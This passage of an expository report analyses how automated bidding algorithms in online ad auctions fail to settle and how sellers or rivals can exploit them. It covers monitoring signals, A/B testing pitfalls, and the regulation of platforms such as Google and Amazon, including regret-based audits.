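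Suppose a campaign spends 40% of its money on searches for its own brand, where the ratio is 0.2, and 60% on general searches against other rivals, where it is 0.9. The average is 0.62, so the campaign passes. If the advertiser splits it into two campaigns with separate budgets, the brand campaign fails because its ratio is 0.2. Merging them restores stability, but the advertiser can no longer control each budget separately.

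A platform can also pool the impressions themselves by hiding what distinguishes them. Suppose two kinds of user are equally common. One advertiser values the first kind at $2, another values the second kind at $2, and neither wants the other kind. If the platform sells the two kinds separately in second-price auctions, each impression yields $2 of value but no revenue. If it sells them as one kind, each impression is worth $1 on average to both advertisers and sells for $1, but half the value is lost. Pooling also brings bids closer together, so a small change in a multiplier changes who wins many impressions, and the step size must be smaller.

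### Reserve prices

A reserve price does not change when bids change, so it can set a steady price in place of a rival's bid. In the three-bidder ring, a reserve of exactly 2 on each item leaves no bidder any slack, and multipliers that start below 2 never change. With a reserve of 1.9, rivals' bids still set the price near the balanced point, which remains unstable, though prices cannot fall below 1.9. With a reserve of 2.1, no bidder can meet its target and nothing sells. A reserve therefore stops this cycle only if the platform knows the bidders' values very precisely.

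Reserve prices are more useful against the low revenue that Kolumbus and Nisan found in second-price auctions among profit maximisers, where the runner-up never learns to bid its value. Suppose two bidders have fixed values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the runner-up's bids stay spread evenly between zero and its value, which is close to what their simulation showed.

| | No reserve | Reserve of 0.5 |
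|---|---|---|
| Revenue with truthful bids | 0.333 | 0.417 |
| Revenue with a runner-up that does not learn | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Shortfall | 50% | 8% |

The reserve of 0.5 leaves the item unsold a quarter of the time, when both values are below it, and does not remove the shortfall. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) proves that for uniformly distributed values, any reserve that both bidders could exceed leaves revenue below the forecast by a constant amount, however many auctions take place.

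### Why truthful auctions without randomness fail

Aggarwal and colleagues study two profit-maximising bidders whose values stay fixed while they learn by multiplicative weights. Neither bids above its value, and after each auction both find out what every possible bid would have earned.

In any truthful auction without randomness, a bidder wins if its bid reaches a threshold set by the rival's bid, and pays that threshold. Once the winner has stopped making low bids, all of the runner-up's bids fall below the threshold it needs to win, so they earn nothing. Therefore, the problem that Kolumbus and Nisan found in second-price auctions affects every such auction where the winner makes a profit.

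How much the runner-up learns before the winner abandons low bids depends on both bidders' step sizes. The winner abandons them after a number of rounds proportional to 1/η_W, where η_W is its step size. Each of those rounds changes the runner-up's weights in proportion to its own step size, η_R. Suppose the runner-up starts with equal weights on its true value and some lower bid, and bidding the true value earns it 0.1/η_W more in total over the early rounds. If the step sizes are equal, the weight on the true value ends up only e^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times the weight on the lower bid. If η_R is 50 times η_W, it ends up e^5 ≈ 148 times as large.

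Aggarwal and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions the runner-up's bid converges to its true value if the ratio of the runner-up's step size to the winner's, η_R/η_W, grows without limit as the number of auctions increases. If the ratio stays bounded, the average bid remains too low. A platform can hardly use this result, because it would have to give the larger step size to the bidder with the lower value before knowing which bidder that is.

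### How randomness restores the incentive to learn

The runner-up keeps learning if bidding its value earns it strictly more than any other bid, whatever the rival does. This requires every increase in its bid to raise its chance of winning, so the auction must sometimes let the lower bidder win.

The staircase auction that Aggarwal and colleagues propose does this. It picks one of the two bidders at random, without looking at the bids, and gives that bidder the item with a probability equal to its bid. A winner pays half its bid. A bidder with value v that bids b therefore expects

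vb/2 − b²/4

A bidder with value v has an expected payoff from bidding b that is (v − b)²/4 lower than from bidding v. If its value is 0.5, its expected payoff is 0.04 from a bid of 0.2, 0.06 from a bid of 0.4 and 0.0625 from a bid of 0.5.

Used alone, the staircase auction is a poor way to sell. With truthful bidders whose values are 1 and 0.5, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time and average revenue is 0.3125, compared with 0.5 in a second-price auction. But if a platform uses the staircase auction for a random 5% of its auctions and the second-price auction for the rest, average revenue from these bidders is 0.49. In the simulation by Kolumbus and Nisan, the pure second-price auction earned about 0.27.

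Learning is slow when only a small share of auctions are staircase auctions. With bids in steps of 0.1, a bid of 0.5 earns the runner-up only 0.0025 more per staircase auction than a bid of 0.4. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, the runner-up needs about 120,000 staircase auctions to give 0.5 a weight 20 times that of 0.4. If one auction in 20 is a staircase auction, this takes up to 2.4 million auctions in total.

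Running all the staircase auctions first and then switching to second-price rules works better. After the switch, the runner-up loses every auction and its weights stop changing, so its bids stay near 0.5 through the same inertia that used to keep them low. Over five million auctions, the 120,000 staircase auctions cost at most 2.4% of the forecast revenue, and bids that remain slightly low cost about another 1%. Without the initial staircase auctions, the loss was about 46%.

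Aggarwal and colleagues prove how these losses grow with the number of auctions, T. If a fixed share q of auctions is random, learning takes on the order of √T/q rounds, and the random auctions cost on the order of qT. The total loss is smallest when q is about T^(−1/4), which makes it grow like T^(3/4). If the rules instead change once, at a preset time, the loss grows only like √T. For 100 million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithms, these losses are 1% and 0.01% of revenue. No truthful auction can achieve a slower growth rate than T^(3/4) if the rules stay fixed, or than √T if they can change.

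In the long run, revenue approaches what the best auction would earn from rational bidders. Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that, under standard assumptions, this is a second-price auction with a suitable reserve, so randomness adds no revenue when bidders are rational, though it does when they are learning. Advertisers also gain almost nothing by misreporting their values, because each autobidder learns to bid whatever value its advertiser reports.

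The method needs values that stay fixed until bidders finish the learning phase. In this example, a bidder in 50,000 auctions a day that changes its value daily would never finish. If bidders' values vary so much that their ranking often changes, they learn without added randomness. The proofs do not cover budgets or return targets, so they give no reason to expect that randomness would stop a pacing cycle.

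### How a seller can exploit a predictable learner

The same slow reaction to past results lets a seller collect more than a fair price. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider one buyer who draws a new value for the item in each round. Half the time the value is 1/4, and otherwise it is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1. Against a rational buyer, the best fixed price earns 1/4 per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds.

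Suppose the buyer can bid only 0 or 1 and uses a mean-based algorithm that keeps a separate score for each value. The score here is total profit rather than average profit. For the first 600 rounds, the seller gives the item away to anyone who bids 1. After that, the seller charges 1 for it.

| Buyer's value | Score of bidding 1 after round 600 | Change per round at a price of 1 | Bids 1 until |
|---|---|---|---|
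| 1/4 | 150 | −0.75 | Round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | −0.50 | Round 1,200 |
| 1 | 600 | 0 | Round 1,200 |

From round 601 to round 800 the buyer always buys, earning the seller 200. In the last 400 rounds it buys half the time, earning the seller another 200. Total revenue is 400, a third more than with the best fixed price. The buyer makes a profit of 150, compared with 300 at a fixed price of 1/4, but has no regret, because no fixed bid for any value would have done better.

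With more possible bids, the seller can take almost the entire value of 600. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several buyers.

These schemes require buyers to bid above their values, but a seller can also exploit a buyer that never does so. Suppose the reserve in a first-price auction is 1/2 for the first 400 rounds and 1/4 afterwards, and the buyer can bid 1/4 or 1/2. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because its record for 1/4 includes 400 rounds in which that bid would have lost. Revenue is 350. Reserves that fall over time look ordinary, so an advertiser would find this scheme harder to notice than free items.

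### What a rival can gain

*Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions* finds that a rival cannot exploit mean-based learners in this way in a standard first-price auction, where values do not vary. If a learner has a budget, a rival can also exploit it by making it run out of money.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* works out an example with second-price payments. Two value maximisers have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each can spend 1 per auction on average. In equilibrium both use a multiplier of 6 and win an average value of 0.333. But if one is a learner that uses the additive update, its rival can do better by bidding as if its value v were v/√3 + 1/3. The rival then bids even on impressions that are worthless to it, which raises the learner's costs. The learner's multiplier therefore falls to 4.82, and the rival pays less for what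 it wins. The rival's average value rises to 0.359, while the learner's falls to 0.293.

The paper proves that if this learner takes suitably small steps, even a rival that keeps changing its strategy gains at most on the order of T^(2/3) in total over the best it could do by committing in advance to one strategy, or to two used one after the other. Fast adjustment alone would not guarantee this bound. In a three-action game in the paper, a rival leads gradient descent around a loop and earns 0.5 per round instead of 0.333. A pacing multiplier is a single number that can only move up and down, so the proof can limit what a rival gains by moving it.

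The proof assumes that the learner's positive values are never tiny compared with its rival's, which holds if values are recorded in whole cents. In a market where the learner often valued impressions at almost nothing, a rival nearly doubled the value it obtained, from about 0.25 to 0.49 per auction, by spending most of its budget in the first half of the auctions and then repeating one very low bid. The learner's multiplier rose too slowly to outbid it.

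### Strategically robust learning

*Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) calls a bidding algorithm strategically robust if a seller who knows the algorithm cannot, in the long run, earn more per round than from the best single auction. Braverman and colleagues gave an earlier algorithm with this property. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (2024) used a form of gradient descent to combine robustness with regret that grows no faster than √T over T rounds.

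Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that any low-regret algorithm becomes robust if the buyer uses it to learn the share of values at which to make each bid, instead of keeping a separate score for each value. In the example with free items, the buyer needs to learn only the share s of values, counted from the highest down, at which it bids 1. Raising s slightly adds purchases at the lowest value at which the buyer currently buys, so the score of bidding 1 changes in each round by that value minus the price.

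With multiplicative weights, s is close to 1 during the free rounds, so the score rises by 1/4 per round to 150. It then falls by 0.75 per round and reaches zero at round 800. The buyer now stops bidding 1 at a value of 1/2 as well as at 1/4, because both values share the same score. Ignoring the short transition, the seller earns 200 up to round 800 and 100 afterwards, the same 300 it could have earned with a fixed price. Gradient descent reacts faster because s cannot rise above 1, so gains from the free rounds do not accumulate. The seller then earns only about 150.

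Zhao proves that if all n bidders learn in this way with multiplicative weights, total revenue over T rounds exceeds T times Myerson's optimum by at most the order of n√(T ln K), where K is the number of possible bids. This holds even if the seller changes the auction every round, as long as higher bids never reduce the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing. The bidders must know how their own values are distributed, and the theorem covers only profit maximisers without budgets. A platform that supplies such bidding software gives up the extra revenue but can assure advertisers that its reserve prices do not exploit them.

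### Signals worth monitoring

**Variance of multipliers.** Yang and colleagues recommend tracking how much multipliers fluctuate, because large swings imply regret when a bidder faces many closely priced impressions. A practical measure is the standard deviation of the log multiplier, after subtracting its usual value for that hour of the day. This measure does not detect multipliers that are steady but wrong, such as the constant 0.7 in the four-item example. It can also raise false alarms when bids change but the same bidders still win the same impressions.

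**Spending against target.** The bidder described earlier, which alternated between spending 8 and 32 cents, was on target over every pair of auctions but 60% off in each one. The platform must therefore measure spending over periods much shorter than the suspected cycle. But very short periods are noisy. A campaign that wins about 100 impressions an hour at similar prices will typically miss its hourly target by 10% by chance. Spending also doesn't measure value, so a learner that a rival is exploiting can still appear on target.

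**Wins far below the bid.** A platform can record how much each campaign spends on impressions priced at less than half its bid, and which rivals set those prices. Wide margins indicate price pressure before any swings begin, but they are harmless if the price comes from a reserve or from a rival that doesn't adjust its bids. The platform should also record narrow wins. If a rival sets the price for $600 of a campaign's spending, and $3 of that goes on impressions won by less than 2%, the displacement effect is $3 / 0.02 = $150. The ratio of this effect to the $600 is 0.25, which is too low if other rivals look similar. Both measures describe only current bids and can change quickly when a competitor leaves.

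The timing of fluctuations helps to distinguish those caused by daily traffic from those caused by a bidding cycle. Daily traffic tends to move many campaigns together, whereas in the three-bidder cycle the three multipliers peak one after another, a third of a cycle apart.

### Tests and forecasts when bids have not settled

An A/B test that applies a new rule to a random half of auctions can mislead when campaigns have budgets. Suppose all campaigns in a market spend their full budgets, which total $1,000 a day, and the new rule raises payments by 10% for the same bids. If each campaign uses one multiplier for both halves, the treated half brings in $524 and the other half $476, so the rule appears to raise revenue by 10%. After a full launch, campaigns' multipliers fall until total spending is $1,000 again, so revenue does not increase.

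The platform can avoid this by splitting every campaign in two, giving each part its own budget and multiplier, and letting it compete only within its own group. Both groups then earn $500. Small test groups also need a correction to the step size. If autobidders adjust once an hour, a group with 5% of the auctions produces 5% of the usual error per adjustment, which has the same effect as a step size 20 times smaller. The earlier two-bidder market, which was chaotic at η = 1.5, would behave as if η were 0.075 and settle smoothly. Multiplying the test group's step size by 20 restores the original dynamics, but it also amplifies noise.

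The test must also run long enough for bidders to adjust. When display exchanges switched to first-price auctions, revenue on one platform stayed above its estimated old level for about four weeks, so a two-week test could have shown a gain that soon disappeared. If the distance from equilibrium shrinks by 20% a day, 11% of it remains after ten days and about 1% after 20. The platform should discard results from this adjustment period.

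If bids cycle, no such period is long enough. Suppose revenue swings by a fraction a above and below its average in a smooth cycle of P days. The average over a test of L days can then be wrong by up to

aP / (πL)

When a 15-day test measures a ten-day cycle with swings of 20%, the error in each group can reach 4.2%. If two groups are at opposite points in their cycles, the measured difference between them can be wrong by 8.5%. The test needs to run for 64 days to keep the error in each group below 1%, unless the platform knows the cycle length and measures over whole cycles.

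Some platforms might instead alternate the entire market between two rules. This avoids splitting budgets, but learning bidders carry their scores from one period to the next. In the example by Braverman and colleagues, a price of 1 earns 0.67 per round right after the free period, while a buyer that had never received free items would pay 0.25 per round on average.

Revenue forecasts have similar problems. Replaying old auctions with fixed bids repeats the error of the shared-budget test, and an equilibrium forecast assumes that bids settle. In the chaotic one-bidder market described earlier, an equilibrium forecast would be 50% too high. A designer can get a better forecast by simulating bidders that adapt, starting them from several points, and reporting the range of weekly revenue as well as the average.

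### Matching remedies to symptoms

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers peak one after another, and campaigns win far below their bids | Price pressure in a thin segment | Add a first-price share, or merge the campaign with one in a busier segment |
| Bids jump above and below the same level at successive updates | Steps too large for the response of spending or slack | Set a step limit for each campaign from its narrow wins |
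| Spending is on target each month but swings within days | A cycle between autobidders, or daily traffic | Halve all step sizes; if the period doubles, treat it as a cycle |
| The multiplier is steady, but the budget remains unspent while useful impressions are available | A poor starting point, or steps that are too small | Start from a computed equilibrium, or raise the step size within its limit |
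| The same bidder always loses and bids far below its value | A losing bidder with nothing to learn | Set a reserve price, or begin with a phase of staircase auctions |
| A buyer keeps paying more than its value after a period of low prices | A seller exploiting a mean-based learner | Use strategically robust learning, and keep reserves fixed |
| A gain in an A/B test disappears after launch | Shared budgets, or bids that had not finished adjusting | Split budgets between groups, rescale step sizes and extend the test |

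## What regulators can ask of automated bidding

The same firm may run an ad auction, supply the software that bids in it and report the results to advertisers. Its interests differ from the advertisers' because higher bids usually bring it more revenue. Yang and colleagues note that a large and growing share of buyers delegate their bidding, and that platforms provide many of the bidding agents. An advertiser can compare its total spend with its total sales, but usually cannot see most of the competing bids or the rule that set its own.

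A lawsuit against Amazon shows how much advertisers rely on what a platform tells them. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and 22 states sued the company for deceptive and unfair practices (FTC, 2026). According to the FTC, Amazon told advertisers for years that a winner would pay one cent more than the next highest bidder. Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* cites the complaint as saying that by 2024 Amazon charged winners in its largest ad program their full bid close to 80% of the time. An internal document describes advertisers who bid $100 or $1,000 because they trusted the second-price rule. Amazon replies that no advertiser ever pays more than its bid, and denies a company-wide effort to deceive.

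The case concerns payments rather than bidding software, but the two interact. Charging winners what they bid weakens the price pressure that makes bids cycle, so a hidden surcharge could make bids steadier while advertisers paid more. Steady bids therefore don't show that a platform treats advertisers fairly.

### What non-convergence adds

If bids always settled at a single equilibrium, an auditor could in principle work out the result from the advertisers' values, their constraints and the auction rules. When bids cycle, or when a market has several equilibria, the result also depends on step sizes and starting multipliers. The platform sets these for its own autobidders, and advertisers don't see them.

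In the earlier market with two bidders and two items, any small lead grows until one bidder wins both items, so a platform could decide the winner by starting one multiplier at 2.01 and the other at 2.00. Both advertisers would still meet their return targets, so neither would see anything wrong in their reports. A default that gives older campaigns slightly higher starting multipliers would have the same effect, even if the platform did not intend it.

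Yang and colleagues conclude from their impossibility theorem that a platform cannot, in general, promise every advertiser a result close to the best it could have had in hindsight. Any promise has to rest on assumptions about the particular market or concern a total, such as liquid welfare. Regulators can therefore ask what evidence supports a platform's claim that its software gets each advertiser the most for its budget. In the US, the FTC needs no new power to do this, because the law already prohibits deceptive claims.

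### Where the law stands in late 2026

| Law or case | Status | Reach into bidding software |
|---|---|---|
| US ad-tech case against Google | Court chose remedies in September 2026; final judgment still unsigned in early October | Where Google Ads sends bids, not how it adjusts them |
| FTC and states against Amazon | Allegations | What the platform tells advertisers about prices |
| European Commission ad-tech decision | Binding on Google, under appeal; remedy undecided in September 2026 | Where Google's buying tool places bids |
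| EU Digital Markets Act | In force | Reports to advertisers, not the bidding rule |
| UK competition work | Provisional findings; power to set rules for Google's search services | Possible, through rules that the authority may set |
| California law on common pricing algorithms | In force | Uncertain |
| New York law on rent-setting algorithms | In force | None |

The US case against Google began with the tools that publishers use to sell ads. In April 2025 a federal court found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets. On September 2, 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, and ordered changes in conduct instead. A proposed judgment from September 2025 excluded Google Ads, the company's most popular buying tool (Department of Justice, 2025). Google later promised that Google Ads would not bid in a discriminatory way (Department of Justice,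 2026) and agreed to disclose how its auctions work.

Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, explains that the remedies bar Google from steering bids from Google Ads to its own exchange unless advertisers instruct it to in order to meet return targets. The remedies last six years, under a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee. They do not cover DV360, the buying tool that large advertisers use. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, adds that they cover only display ads on the open web, not search, social media or mobile apps. When the two sides filed a draft judgment on October 2, they still disagreed about deadlines, data rights and the monitor's authority.

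The exception for return targets will be hard to police if prices cycle. Suppose Google's software sends more of a campaign's bids to AdX because the return there was 2% higher last week. Another exchange may have the higher return next week, so the monitor would have to compare returns over whole cycles before accepting or rejecting that explanation.

The European Commission went further, finding Google dominant in ad-buying tools for the open web as well as in publishers' ad servers, and fined it €2.95 billion in September 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising* (2025). Among other practices, it condemned Google Ads' placing of bids mainly on AdX, as McDermott's *The saga continues* describes. The changes Google must make are still undecided. The Next Web's *Brussels said only a breakup would fix Google’s ad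 tech* reported in September 2026 that the Commission was still assessing a compliance plan from November 2025, and that Google was appealing.

The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for very large platforms, gives advertisers rights to information. Article 5(9) requires a platform to give advertisers, on request, free daily information on what they paid for each ad and which metrics determined the price. Article 6(8) adds access to the platform's tools for measuring performance and to the data needed for independent checks. Google has had to comply with the Act in full since March 7, 2024 (European Commission, 2026). Neither provision mentions multipliers or step sizes. Daily figures would reveal a ten-day cycle but would average out one that repeats several times a day.

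Pinsent Masons mentions that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has examined ad tech separately. The authority's provisional findings of September 2024 dealt directly with bidding software, including the charge that Google altered advertisers' bids to make them worth more in AdX's auction than in rival exchanges' auctions. Provisional findings create no duties, but in October 2025 the authority also gave Google "strategic market status" in search. This allows the authority to set rules of conduct that could cover automated bidding for search ads.

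Legislators aimed recent US state laws on pricing algorithms mainly at sellers and landlords. New York's law covers only residential rents. California's, in force since January 2026, applies to any method that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The California law prohibits using such a method as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone into adopting the price the method recommends. An autobidder that a platform supplies to competing advertisers might fit the definition, since a bid is an offer to pay a price. But running the same software is not by itself an agreement or coercion, so ordinary autobidding is probably not prohibited.

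### Testing an algorithm by its regret

Under competition law, regulators usually look for an agreement, which is hard to find when algorithms learn from market data. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing the results instead. They study sellers that use algorithms to set prices. Their standard requires an algorithm's prices to be close to the best response to market conditions, and a regulator checks this with a statistical test on the data the algorithm has collected. An algorithm that has settled on a collusive price fails because it could have earned more by undercutting its rivals.

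The standard is low calibrated regret, which applies swap regret to prices. A seller meets the standard if it could not have earned much more by replacing any price it used with another. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that requiring only low ordinary regret is too weak, because an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that meets this requirement into charging more than the competitive price.

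The proposal concerns sellers, but an auditor could use the same test to detect bidders who bid too low. Suppose a bidder in first-price auctions values each impression at $5 and nearly always bids $2, which wins 40% of the time and earns it $1.20 on average. A bid of $3 would win 70% of the time and earn $1.40, so its regret is 20 cents per auction. The auditor can discover this only with evidence about $3 bids. If the bidder tries $3 in a random 5% of auctions, the auditor can compare the two averages directly.

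Suppose the auditor fails any bidder whose estimated regret exceeds 10 cents. With 10,000 auctions, 500 of them at $3, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 cents. The auditor would then wrongly pass this bidder, or wrongly fail a similar one with no regret, only 1% to 2% of the time. With 500 auctions in total, the standard error is about 20 cents, and each mistake happens about 30% of the time. Comparing many alternative bids makes false alarms more likely, because the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high.

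The auditor must also know the bidder's value. If the value were $4, a bid of $2 would earn 80 cents and a bid of $3 would earn 70, so the same bids would be reasonable. This is less of an obstacle for autobidders than for human bidders, because the platform has a record of each campaign's budget or return target and of its own click predictions.

Random trials cost money, and many algorithms do not make them for every price. The later version of the audit therefore drops the requirement that an algorithm use every price with some probability. It instead calculates "pessimistic" regret, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data. If the bidder in the example had never tried $3, the data could not rule out that a $3 bid would have won every auction and earned $2. The bidder's pessimistic regret would then be 80 cents, and it would fail the audit for lack of data, although its true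 regret is 20 cents. If the platform revealed the lowest winning bid after each auction, the pessimistic regret would fall to the true figure.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang interpret their audit as a per se rule, under which a failed test would establish a violation without separate proof of an agreement or of harm. No law described here contains such a rule.

### Honest bidders that fail and colluders that pass

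An honest autobidder caught in a cycle can fail this test. The bidder described earlier that alternates between multipliers of 0.4 and 0.8 wins about 5% less value than it could have, so it would fail under any lower tolerance. In the three-bidder ring, regret keeps growing, so more data would make failure more certain. These figures use ordinary regret. Calibrated regret is at least as high, because the replacements it allows include using the same multiplier in every round.

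Some cycling bidders would pass. In the two-bidder market with a step size of ln 3, each bidder alternates between paying 1 and 3 for an item worth 2, so it exactly meets its return target. It could save money by skipping the expensive round, but nothing else on sale would give it as much value for the money saved, so its regret is zero.

If the law required every autobidder to pass the test, some markets would contain a bidder that could not comply, whatever software it used. This is because no fast method gives every constrained bidder low regret in every market, assuming PPAD-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

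In second-price auctions, the test can make the opposite error and pass bidders who collude. For example, two bidders who value an item at $1 and 50 cents could agree that the first will bid $1 and the second will always bid zero. The first then wins for nothing, and the second could win only by bidding more than $1, which would lose it money. Neither bidder has any regret, so both pass the test, while the seller loses 50 cents per auction. The same bids can also arise without an agreement, when a losing bidder has nothing to learn from.

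A regret test is therefore more useful for opening an investigation than for deciding its outcome. It works best on profit maximisers in first-price auctions. For constrained bidders, the auditor has to consider only alternatives that satisfy the constraint, then check the logs for the signs of cycling described earlier.

### Damages and mergers without a settled alternative

A court that awards damages has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the illegal conduct. EU Reporter's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* explains that the Commission's decision is binding proof in national courts in the EU that Google's conduct took place and was illegal. Claimants still have to show how much they lost.

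The simplest way to estimate damages is to replay the recorded bids under lawful rules. Suppose advertisers whose budgets total $1,000 a day buy all 500 available clicks at $2 each, and 40 cents of that price is an unlawful surcharge. The replay gives a price of $1.60 and damages of $200 a day. But autobidders raise their bids when they have money left over. If every advertiser would still have spent its whole budget without the surcharge, the 500 clicks would still have cost $1,000, and advertisers as a group would have lost nothing to the surcharge, though some might have lost clicks to others because of it.

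An expert can allow for this by calculating a new equilibrium, but a market may have more than one. In the earlier example where two bidders have $5.50 each to spend, bidder 2 wins $100 of value in one equilibrium and $55 in the other, and pays the same in both. Bidder 2's claim therefore differs by $45 per round depending on which equilibrium the expert uses, and the auction rules don't determine which is right. Even a unique equilibrium can be misleading if bids would not have settled, as in the chaotic one-bidder market.

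The Amazon case also raises the question of what advertisers would have known. If Amazon had not added a surcharge, those who bid $100 on trust might have kept doing so. If it had disclosed the surcharge, they would have cut their bids, so replaying their old bids would mean little.

An estimate of losses would be easier to defend if it simulated adaptive bidders, as for revenue forecasts, and reported a range. Comparing the market with a similar one that the conduct did not affect avoids assuming equilibrium, but the comparison has to cover as long a period as a reliable A/B test.

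Merger analysis has the same weakness when it compares the equilibrium before a merger with the one after it. Two value maximisers with return targets always settle if they adjust their bids in very small steps, but three may cycle. If two of three bidders merge and share one multiplier, the merger can therefore end a cycle. Comparing the two equilibria would miss this effect because neither includes the swings in bids.

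### What securities rules require of trading algorithms

Algorithmic trading in securities has had binding rules on testing and records for years. Under the EU's MiFID II directive and its detailed standards, an investment firm must test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from live trading before using it. At first the algorithm may trade only within preset limits, such as a maximum number of orders. The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once, and must record who changed the software, when and how. High-frequency traders must also keep time-stamped records of their orders for five years.

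The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to check orders against credit and price limits before the orders reach an exchange. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after a faulty software release. The commission fined it $12 million for breaking the rule.

None of these rules covers ad auctions. Their record-keeping requirements would be easy to apply there, since a platform could log each campaign's multiplier, step size and starting point, along with every change to the software. Limits on new releases would also help, because a platform that moves all its advertisers to a new algorithm at once has no unaffected group for comparison.

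The testing rules would help less. Testing one firm's algorithm against recorded prices can reveal a programming error or a step size that is too large, but the three-bidder cycle appears only when all three bidders adapt together. For ad auctions, the useful test is a joint simulation of all the bidders in a segment. Usually only the platform has the data to run one, so regulators would have to require testing from the platform rather than from each advertiser.

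Rules as strict as those for algorithmic trading are also harder to justify for automated bidding. A crash in securities can spread through loans and portfolios to firms that never used the algorithm. An ad impression expires in a moment and nobody resells it, and a budget limits what an advertiser can lose. Emergency shutdowns are particularly hard to justify, because advertisers would lose all their sales from ads while the shutdown lasted.

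### The case for leaving bidding alone

Gradient pacing guarantees at least half the optimal efficiency even if bids cycle, and equilibria in second-price auctions guarantee no more. This weakens the argument that regulators should require bids to settle. Such a rule could also slow bidders' reactions to real changes in demand, or push platforms towards payment rules that suit advertisers less. However, an advertiser that wins nothing may have a fair complaint even if the market is efficient overall.

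There is little evidence from real auctions that unsettled bidding causes harm. The clearest recorded bidding cycles come from search auctions of the early 2000s, before today's pacing, and regret was low in the simulation on Bing data. The cases against Google and Amazon concern favouritism between exchanges and what advertisers were told. None of them depends on a claim that bids failed to settle, so regulators can pursue these issues without a theory of learning dynamics.

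Platforms also have a reasonable claim to secrecy. Details of a bidding rule are valuable to competitors, and publishing them could hurt the advertisers who use it. In an earlier example, a rival that knew how a learner adapts reduced the learner's average value by 12%. Giving a monitor confidential access avoids most of this problem, as long as the monitor has the authority and skill to use the data. In the Google case, the extent of that authority was one of the points in dispute.

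These objections apply to rules that prescribe how autobidders must behave, but much less to a duty to keep records. Logging one multiplier per hour for a million campaigns produces 24 million numbers a day, which take up less than 200 megabytes. Platforms could also report to each advertiser how much its return varied within the month, and simulate all affected campaigns together before a major software change. These three measures are proposals that none of the laws described here clearly requires. Evidence is thin partly because the platforms hold the data. If regulators could inspect hourly records in confidence, they would be able to see whether cycles occur often enough to need any further rule.
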